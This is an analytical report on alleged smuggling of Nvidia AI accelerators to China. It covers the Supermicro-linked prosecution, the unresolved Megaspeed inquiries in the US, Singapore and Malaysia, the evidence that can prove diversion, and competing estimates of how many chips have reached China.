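The largest case does run through the region, but it is much less settled. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang got executives of a Southeast Asian buyer, Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Bloomberg's sources identify Company-1 as OBON. The servers, which Supermicro often assembled in the United States, then allegedly followed the Taiwan route described earlier and left for China in unmarked boxes.

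Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, and headlines usually give this as the size of the case. Prosecutors have not said how much of that equipment ended up in China overall, but they specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At $400,000 each, that would be about 1,275 servers with 10,200 accelerators. Packaged, they would weigh some 265 tonnes, or two to three loads for a large cargo plane, so the claim is physically plausible even for such a short period. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would fit the $510 million only if each cost more than half a million dollars. The true number will probably remain uncertain until prosecutors produce shipping records in court.

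As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

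In the best-known audit, in August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of such dummies during the scheme.

The auditors counted 2,107 servers, but they were apparently counting boxes and labels, so a replica that looked right from the outside would have passed. Even if all the servers were genuine, the count would have left most of the purchases unexplained. At $280,000 to $400,000 each, 2,107 servers are worth roughly $590 million to $840 million, or about a quarter to a third of the $2.5 billion. Some of the others may have been elsewhere or arrived after August, but anyone comparing the count with the sales ledger would have had reason to question the difference.

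In December 2025 the US Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases itself. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for the visit by changing their labels and serial-number stickers. A recording dated 18 December, the day before the inspection, shows them doing this, and prosecutors have published stills from it. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The recording is strong evidence of intent to deceive, but it does not show where the real servers were. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason to build thousands of replicas if the buyer still had the real servers.

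To show that the servers were bound for China, prosecutors rely on encrypted messages among the defendants, Company-1's executives and brokers with customers in China. The messages allegedly discuss how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them. Prosecutors also state that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a licence to send the servers there.

Prosecutors can also call on Sun, who pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported from the court docket in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The four counts, one more than in the March indictment, include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask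 for it. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw is due in court before then, on 3 May, so the judge will probably know how useful Sun has been when sentencing him.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. According to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), Chang had not appeared in court by October, so the not-guilty pleas entered before then must have been Liaw's and Sun's. A jury cannot treat Sun's guilty plea as proof that Liaw is guilty, but it can weigh any testimony Sun gives.

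Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in March that it had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the accused had deceived the company. The holds and audits support him, since the accused would not have needed to deceive a compliance team that was complicit, but one of the accused was a director and senior executive of the company. In August Supermicro made a narrower claim, that its *current* senior leaders had not known. Its independent directors have opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the oversight of its export compliance.

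The newest defendant, Shao, reportedly owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems (Viviani, 2026, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*). His business makes the case more alarming but does not show that anybody used the servers for military work. Prosecutors now also allege that the defendants diverted equipment on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers.

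A case in Taiwan includes a count of the servers that reached China, which the public part of the New York case lacks. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. If that is right, an estimate based on purchases alone would overstate arrivals by about three-quarters.

### What each kind of evidence adds

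To prove a completed diversion, prosecutors have to connect a particular controlled chip to a destination and show that a required licence was missing and that the accused acted wilfully. The missing licence is usually easy to prove, because the Commerce Department issues licences and can search its own files. Proving the other elements takes several kinds of evidence, each with gaps.

Customs and export records show when a shipment left the country and who its first recipient was. In the ALX case, investigators found at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The records don't show where the goods went next, but they can help prove that an exporter lied about a shipment. ALX, for example, allegedly mislabelled a December 2024 shipment containing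 GPUs that needed a licence for export to China.

**Payments** can help identify the buyer behind the forwarder. ALX received no money from the companies to which it supposedly exported, but it received many payments from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. A third party may pay an honest exporter, as the Japanese leasing company does in the first invented order, but it is much harder to explain why none of the supposed recipients ever paid.

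The payments in the EarthMade case are more ambiguous evidence. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Greg Lui's company received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving cargo rather than buying it, so someone else probably supplied the money. The transfers alone do not show whether that person was Chinese.

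Messages are the best evidence of what people knew, and often the only evidence of a destination that the official papers conceal. Investigators searched ALX's office and found messages on the two defendants' phones about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American law. But messages describe plans, which can fall through, as those in Georgia did. They are stronger evidence when followed by a shipment or payment that matches the date and amount discussed.

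Seized goods are the best proof of what the accused were shipping, because a technician can read the chip's model and nobody has to rely on an invoice. But goods held as evidence in the United States have not reached China. In the Florida case, prosecutors want to confiscate 50 H200s that the group was allegedly about to export. The 400 older A100s that prosecutors say reached China are gone, so that allegation has to rest on other evidence, such as the $3.89 million that the group allegedly received from China (Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025)). If that money paid only for the A100s, it comes to about $9,700 each.

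Serial numbers could close this gap. Matching the number on a server in Shenzhen to a factory's packing list would connect that machine to one order and one buyer. No such match appears to have become public in the six cases. The Supermicro allegations also show that a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, because somebody can move the sticker to another machine.

**Witnesses** can connect the other evidence, for instance by explaining which order a vague message refers to. A cooperating defendant has usually seen the scheme from inside but also hopes for a lighter sentence, which defence lawyers will point out to the jury. Sun's account will therefore carry most weight where the messages or the video confirm it.

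Testimony from someone outside the deal may be more convincing. In one EarthMade transaction, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China. This is the most specific public statement about where any of Lui's servers went. Its value depends on how the alleged co-conspirator knew this and whether the court admits it. A buyer based in China could also have taken delivery elsewhere, although a sale to a company headquartered in China would have needed a licence wherever the servers were delivered. Kovar sought comment from Lui, whose company's telephone played a recorded message.

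Few of the other defendants have publicly given their side. In the Florida case, Fortune (2025) got no response from Brian Raymond, who allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company, and could not reach the other three defendants. Corvex, which had been about to hire Raymond, said it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn its offer. Axelbank (2026) reports in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* that a Tampa man has since pleaded guilty to export violations over the sham real-estate office at the centre of that case. Freifeld reported in August 2025 that Nvidia declined to comment on the ALX case.

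## An unresolved case: Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that buys accelerators and rents out time on them. Police searched its Indonesian subsidiary. Within three years of its founding, Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its purchases are well documented, but the location of much of the equipment is in dispute. By early December 2026, no country appeared to have charged Megaspeed itself with an offence.

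### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming group, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. That November a Singaporean businessman's shell company bought it, and four days later Nvidia appointed it an official cloud partner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 accelerators. More than half were Blackwell chips, which have always required an American licence to ship to China.

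These totals come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, as Crypto News Navigator notes. They cover only arrivals, as do the platform's records of OBON's imports into Thailand.

Reuters has since reviewed 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. They total $13.3 billion, but this is a poor measure of purchases because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The equipment orders are more useful. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed its largest with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on an American trade blacklist.

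| Speedmatrix's largest listed orders | Value, $ million | Accelerators, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | 578 | 18,896 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | 265 | 8,704 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | 547 | 17,984 |
| 818 H200 servers | 199 | 6,544 |
| 249 GB300 modules | 804 | 17,928 |
| Total | 2,393 | 70,056 |

The estimates assume eight accelerators per server and 72 per GB300 module, a Blackwell system the size of a large refrigerator. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, but most of the GB300 order appears to have done so. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025. That is about $44,850 a chip, the same price as in the order.

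The records also indicate who was going to use these chips. They repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, as a customer. One agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) A GB300 chip is rated at about 2.5 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, so 17,928 of them would supply exactly 44,820. Another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules", the same number as the H200 servers in one of the orders.

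Deposits from Apex may also explain how a company with so little cash could buy so much. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than the $3.23 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 module in July. If Apex paid these deposits, it was putting up roughly the full price of the equipment it would rent. A new cloud company without much credit could reasonably ask for deposits that large, but the accounts might look similar if a Chinese company were buying equipment through a front.

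If Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese parent, its purchases could count as diversion even if every chip were still in Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and run entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. American investigators have been examining Megaspeed's ownership.

### Inquiries in three countries

The Departments of Commerce and Justice set out the timeline of the American investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal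 investigation. The departments promised to act on any criminal conduct "that may have occurred" but did not allege any.

The June check probably revealed little about the servers. It apparently took place in Singapore, while the equipment was supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, reports that two employees were in Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the check as voluntary, whereas the American departments call it an "enforcement action". Neither government has published a count from the visit. BIS had inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024, and according to Tom's Hardware, what inspectors saw there added to their suspicions. That inspection produced no public proof of re-export to China either.

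Singapore's inquiry, which began in February 2025, is examining whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. According to the ministry, the companies under investigation exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the equipment then went somewhere other than the declared destination. Police asked Supermicro for information but received limited cooperation, and from July 2025 they sought American help in getting more.

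In February 2026 Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Megaspeed is not accused in the charges against Li Ming or over the 917 servers.

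Malaysia is examining imports by Speedmatrix. Its trade ministry says the company rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry also denied that its routine visits to those data centres had cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry and customs are reviewing re-exports of chips that Speedmatrix or Megaspeed imported. Re-exports made before Malaysia's permit rule took effect in July 2025 could have broken American rules without breaking the Malaysian one.

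On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. BIS will refuse their applications by default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), it based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not find that any had occurred. The listing shows how worried American officials are, but because it rests on risk, it does not establish where the chips went.

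The next day Singapore said it was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls (The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026)). This is notable because Singapore does not itself enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

The most specific official accusation came on 8 December, when New York prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted equipment for Megaspeed. The allegation is untested, and Megaspeed is not a defendant. The company has denied wrongdoing throughout and says it complies with American export controls.

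### The dispute over the Commerce inquiry

Nvidia's role in the handover from Commerce to Justice is also in dispute. Stanciuc (2026), recounting reporting by The New York Times in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, writes that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, e-mailed the Commerce agents on the case in August 2025. Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official in charge of chip controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the e-mails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the newspaper, Kessler told the agents to keep handling the case strictly by the rules.

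Some officials still considered the contact a breach of procedure that could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement, published a week after the newspaper's report, mentions neither the e-mails nor a pause. It says only that Justice's lead role followed the June check. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports but, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) points out, did not say which ones.

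In both accounts, Justice took over after the check, but they leave different impressions of why. The request to pause, with its date, would help show whether Nvidia's intervention prompted the handover or only came shortly before it. Even if the intervention was improper, it would not be evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China. But a pause could have made the chips harder to trace, because they could be moved while nobody was inspecting them.

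Nvidia's account of the "no sell" decision is hard to follow. The company says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Yet Speedmatrix's order for 249 complete GB300 modules is dated July, and the matching chips arrived in November. Aivres may have used chips it already had or could still get from other companies. Also in November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

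### Chips, megawatts and inspection counts

Nobody has published a full count of Megaspeed's accelerators. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Bloomberg then reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw at Megaspeed's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. In December Nvidia said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

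Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The error was in a list of sales, so it does not necessarily mean that 50,000 chips are missing. But an inspector with an incomplete list can find every item on it and still overlook thousands of others, so Nvidia's statement that everything was in place is reliable only if its staff had a complete list.

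Electricity provides a rough check that does not depend on Nvidia. A Blackwell server draws 14.5 kilowatts, and an older H100 or H200 server draws about 10. If half of the 136,000 accelerators were Blackwell chips and the rest were older ones, running them all would take roughly 210 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's largest site by far, at Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, had 68.4 megawatts earmarked for the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That is enough for about 45,000 accelerators, or a third of the imports.

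Megaspeed was arranging more space. The records seen by Reuters include a May 2025 agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts over seven years and an August 2025 proposal from Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts. Together with Bridge, these would have provided 264 megawatts, more than enough to run its accelerators. But Computility was to deliver its site in 2026, and it is unclear when the YTL space was ready, so in November 2025 Megaspeed probably owned far more accelerators than it could run. That makes a large stock in warehouses plausible, though a company that had never intended to run all its accelerators would also own more than it could run.

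### Four explanations

The missing chips may have been in data centres that the inspectors did not visit, in storage, or in China. Chinese customers may also have been renting equipment that was in place. More than one of these may be true, since a company with 136,000 accelerators can run some, store some and lose track of others.

| Explanation | Record that would confirm it | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
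|---|---|---|
| In place | Suppliers' serial numbers matched to chips in the racks, plus electricity readings | Nvidia saw large quantities at Bridge in autumn 2025 |
| In storage | Dated warehouse ledgers with serial numbers, checked against opened crates | Nvidia's statement about warehouses, without a number |
| Sent to China | A serial number in China that matches a shipment to Megaspeed | Prosecutors' and anonymous officials' allegations; a rack in Shanghai of uncertain origin |
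| In place, rented by Chinese customers | Contracts, payments and user logs for machines at a known site | Contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary, of which Reuters could not confirm delivery |

The best evidence that equipment was in place is out of date. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that the cloud company Zenlayer had taken over all 68.4 megawatts, so Megaspeed's servers presumably had to move, unless Zenlayer took them over too. Nvidia declined to say whether it knew of the change or had visited recently. Electricity readings would help verify the equipment at any new site, because a dummy server like those alleged in the Supermicro case draws no power.

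Storage is a plausible explanation given the shortage of data-centre space, and a company that expects to wait months for chips has good reason to order them before its building is ready. But the explanation weakens with time, because idle chips lose value. At the average import price of about $34,000, a stock of 50,000 accelerators is worth $1.7 billion and would lose about $340 million a year if its value fell evenly to zero over five years. If Nvidia found crates in December 2025, Megaspeed should by now have installed or sold the accelerators inside, or have a convincing reason for the delay. A dated ledger would show which of these is the case.

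There is firmer evidence of Blackwell equipment in China than of how it got there. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware at a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The loan papers gave a serial number for a GB300 rack with 72 accelerators, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. When a second company borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a GB200 server at the same site. The site has ties to Megaspeed and its former chief executive.

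A serial number in a bank's files is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because the lender had a reason to check that its collateral existed. The loan is more than four times the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 module, so the collateral probably included more than one rack, unless such equipment costs far more in China. But Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), whereas Speedmatrix's largest known orders went to Aivres. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed amount to "ordinary commercial cooperation". Gigabyte's sales records for that serial number should identify the first buyer, and the records of each later sale would show whether Megaspeed was ever involved.

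Megaspeed's own records best support the explanation that it rented accelerators to Chinese customers. The two orders that match agreements with Apex cover about 36,000 accelerators, a quarter of the imports. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. Nvidia argued that Megaspeed's cloud services were permitted and that such rentals help maintain American leadership in AI. Some politicians and security officials wanted to close what they saw as a loophole. BIS has since issued its rule on remote access.

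The rental agreements with Alibaba's subsidiary indicate who uses the accelerators and make it more likely that Megaspeed meant to install tens of thousands of them in Southeast Asia. They do not account for the chips that Nvidia did not see, because a rented server still stands in a rack and draws power, so an inspector should be able to find it. On the public evidence, the most likely account is that much of the equipment reached data centres and warehouses in the region, largely for Alibaba's use. The number of chips that went to China could be zero or tens of thousands.

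Megaspeed could narrow that range itself. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs, and said it had cooperated with US authorities. The result will be persuasive only if the firm starts from the suppliers' serial numbers instead of Megaspeed's own list, opens the servers, and checks all the sites at about the same time so that no machine is counted twice. But Megaspeed is the firm's client and may choose not to publish the findings.

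## Estimating how many accelerators are diverted

Analysts have no direct count of diverted accelerators, so they rely on court papers, interviews with smugglers, sellers' advertisements and customs records. Their estimates of the flow to China range from tens of thousands of accelerators a year to more than 700,000. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions, which readers can identify and change.

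### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand accelerators into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

The authors drew on investigations by six news outlets and on their own search of three Chinese online platforms for H100s and H200s. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for those offering servers and 400 for those offering cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, which is presumably how the authors estimated a total stock of around 100,000. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since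 some listings may be fake. Several brokers may also be advertising the same GPUs.

The main part of their model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of accelerators each one sells. They assume 38 to 150 vendors, because the Wall Street Journal had found about 70 advertising in July 2024, and monthly sales of 17 to 1,000 accelerators per vendor. With 70 vendors, that sales range gives about 14,000 to 840,000 accelerators a year, whereas doubling the number of vendors only doubles the result.

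The estimate therefore depends mostly on a typical vendor's sales, for which the sources provide the least evidence. The paper's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, the bottom of its range. The paper sets the top much higher because journalists had also found single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips. That is defensible, since a few large dealers can outsell dozens of small ones, but large deals are also the most likely to make the news.

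A second part of the model covers cloud companies that buy directly from server makers and re-export some of the equipment. It assumes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. Three companies that each bought 30,000 and diverted two-thirds would add 60,000 to the total. The model puts the chance that this route was in use in 2024 at only 20 per cent, so the route affects the top of the range far more than the median. The largest allegations since then, against the Supermicro defendants, involve a single big buyer and look more like this route than like diversion by small vendors.

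In support of its estimate, the study wrongly treats the 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore as exports to Singapore, and infers that a fair share went on to China. The model does not use the 18 per cent figure, so correcting the mistake leaves the estimate of 140,000 unchanged but removes one reason for believing it.

### The estimates of 2026

The most detailed of the newer estimates comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. The paper counts in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic, because a newer B200 does the work of more than two H100s. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 physical chips, were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

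Epoch AI compares its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Accelerators smuggled into China, median (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zakaria projected his 2025 figure from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS vendor model for half of its own. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

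The other half of Epoch AI's model starts from a list of alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model reduces this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the flow, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range for this rate is 10 to 80 per cent in the report's text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

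This part of the model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, that implies roughly 130,000 in known cases after the reductions. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent.

Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the list's 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed for 111,000. If Megaspeed's chips all turned out to be in Southeast Asia, and prosecutors could prove the diversion of only the $510 million in Supermicro servers that they specifically allege went to China, the total would fall to about 59,000. The two entries may also overlap, given the later allegation that the Supermicro defendants diverted equipment for Megaspeed.

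Epoch AI counts another 15,600 chips from the Singapore fraud cases as diverted, although none of the accused is charged with diversion. The entries are small, but they show how an estimate can count chips as smuggled on the basis of a false end-user statement.

The vendor half of the model gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two halves by averaging their simulated results, which gives a narrower range than either half alone. The lowest plausible total is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the case list and 230,000 for the vendors. The narrower range would be reasonable if the two halves had independent errors, but some cases appear in both. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to favour 660,000 over 300,000 with any confidence.

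### How each method errs

Apart from counting cases and surveying vendors, analysts can compare trade records, compare sales with installed equipment, or look at the computing power that Chinese developers use.

| Method | What makes the result too low | What makes it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up known cases | Undetected smuggling | Unproven allegations, failed deliveries, the same chips in two cases |
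| Surveying resellers' stock and prices | Private deals, buyers who arrange their own imports | Fake or duplicate listings, chips imported before the controls |
| Comparing two countries' trade records | False declarations on both sides | Goods sent through a third country, ordinary servers |
| Subtracting installed chips from sales | Chips that leave after an inspection, dummies, purchases from outside the region | Storage, late buildings, lawful resale, missed sites |
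| Measuring developers' computing power | Projects that developers keep secret | Lawful purchases, rented chips abroad |

Counting only documented transactions can greatly underestimate the number of diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have held about 440 chips, bringing the total to about 500, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the flow.

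Resale prices show how easy the chips are to get, but not how many are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist put the typical resale price in China at 1.3 times the original price, with delivery within weeks in 2024. Epoch AI allows for 1.5 to 2 times. A modest premium suggests that supply is keeping up with demand, but that could be because smugglers bring in many chips or because buyers want few.

Trade records give the clearest regional estimate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the $400,000 per server assumed earlier, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 8,000 servers containing 64,000 accelerators.

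This mismatch is the kind that smuggling would produce, although mismatched trade figures are usually poor evidence of smuggling. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to declare servers as "components", the label used on the papers for the crates seized at Kuala Lumpur airport. The importer has less reason to lie, because selling controlled chips is not illegal within China. Still, Malaysian-made servers sold through Hong Kong could explain part of the difference, and some of the servers may contain no controlled chips. The $3.2 billion is therefore a good reason to examine individual shipments, but it doesn't show how much equipment was diverted.

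### A gap that shrinks

Much of the gap between accelerators sold and accelerators installed can have an innocent explanation, although subtracting one from the other seems the most direct way to estimate diversion. Suppose suppliers sold 200,000 accelerators to buyers in a region over two years, and a survey finds 120,000 in the region's data centres, leaving a gap of 80,000.

| Invented regional account | Accelerators |
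|---|---|
| Sold to the region | 200,000 |
| Seen in data centres | −120,000 |
| Gap at first sight | 80,000 |
| In distributors' warehouses as ordinary stock | −14,000 |
| In storage because a data centre is late | −22,000 |
| Lawfully resold to buyers in other regions | −18,000 |
| In small data centres that the survey missed | −12,000 |
| Still unexplained | 14,000 |

An analyst who stopped at the third line would report almost six times as many missing accelerators as one who checked the rest. The final figure is also uncertain, because a 10 per cent error in the survey's figure of 120,000 could put the unexplained number as low as 2,000 or as high as 26,000. Some of those accelerators may also be in permitted places that nobody has checked.

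Delays in building data centres are a plausible explanation. Banking executives cited by Teoh said lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres by mid-November 2026. Companies that had already bought servers for those sites may have to store or resell them.

The gap can also miss diversion. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, first reported by The Information, in which a Chinese company bought about 2,400 H100s through Malaysia and kept them in a rented data centre there for some weeks before shipping them to China. A survey during those weeks would have counted them all as installed.

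Analysts without access to suppliers' sales records sometimes use export figures instead. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, nearly five times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But that customs category includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers, so an estimate of diverted accelerators based on it would start from too high a figure.

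Epoch AI uses this method in its entry for Megaspeed. It subtracts the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued from the 136,000 imported, which leaves 50,000. Its model therefore uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China.

### Chips in China and chips used from China

A Chinese company can train a model on accelerators that never leave Malaysia. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used servers with Nvidia chips to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

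Chinese AI models themselves provide little evidence about diversion. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the researchers are right, the developers used Blackwell chips, but the chips could have been in Shanghai or in Johor. Grunewald and Fist note that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The other 20 include models trained on Nvidia chips that their developers could buy lawfully at the time.

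Chinese customers could easily rent more computing power than they get through smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were commercially available to rent. Renting only 7 per cent of those would match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total computing power, not counting chips rented outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but includes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be less than a quarter of that total.

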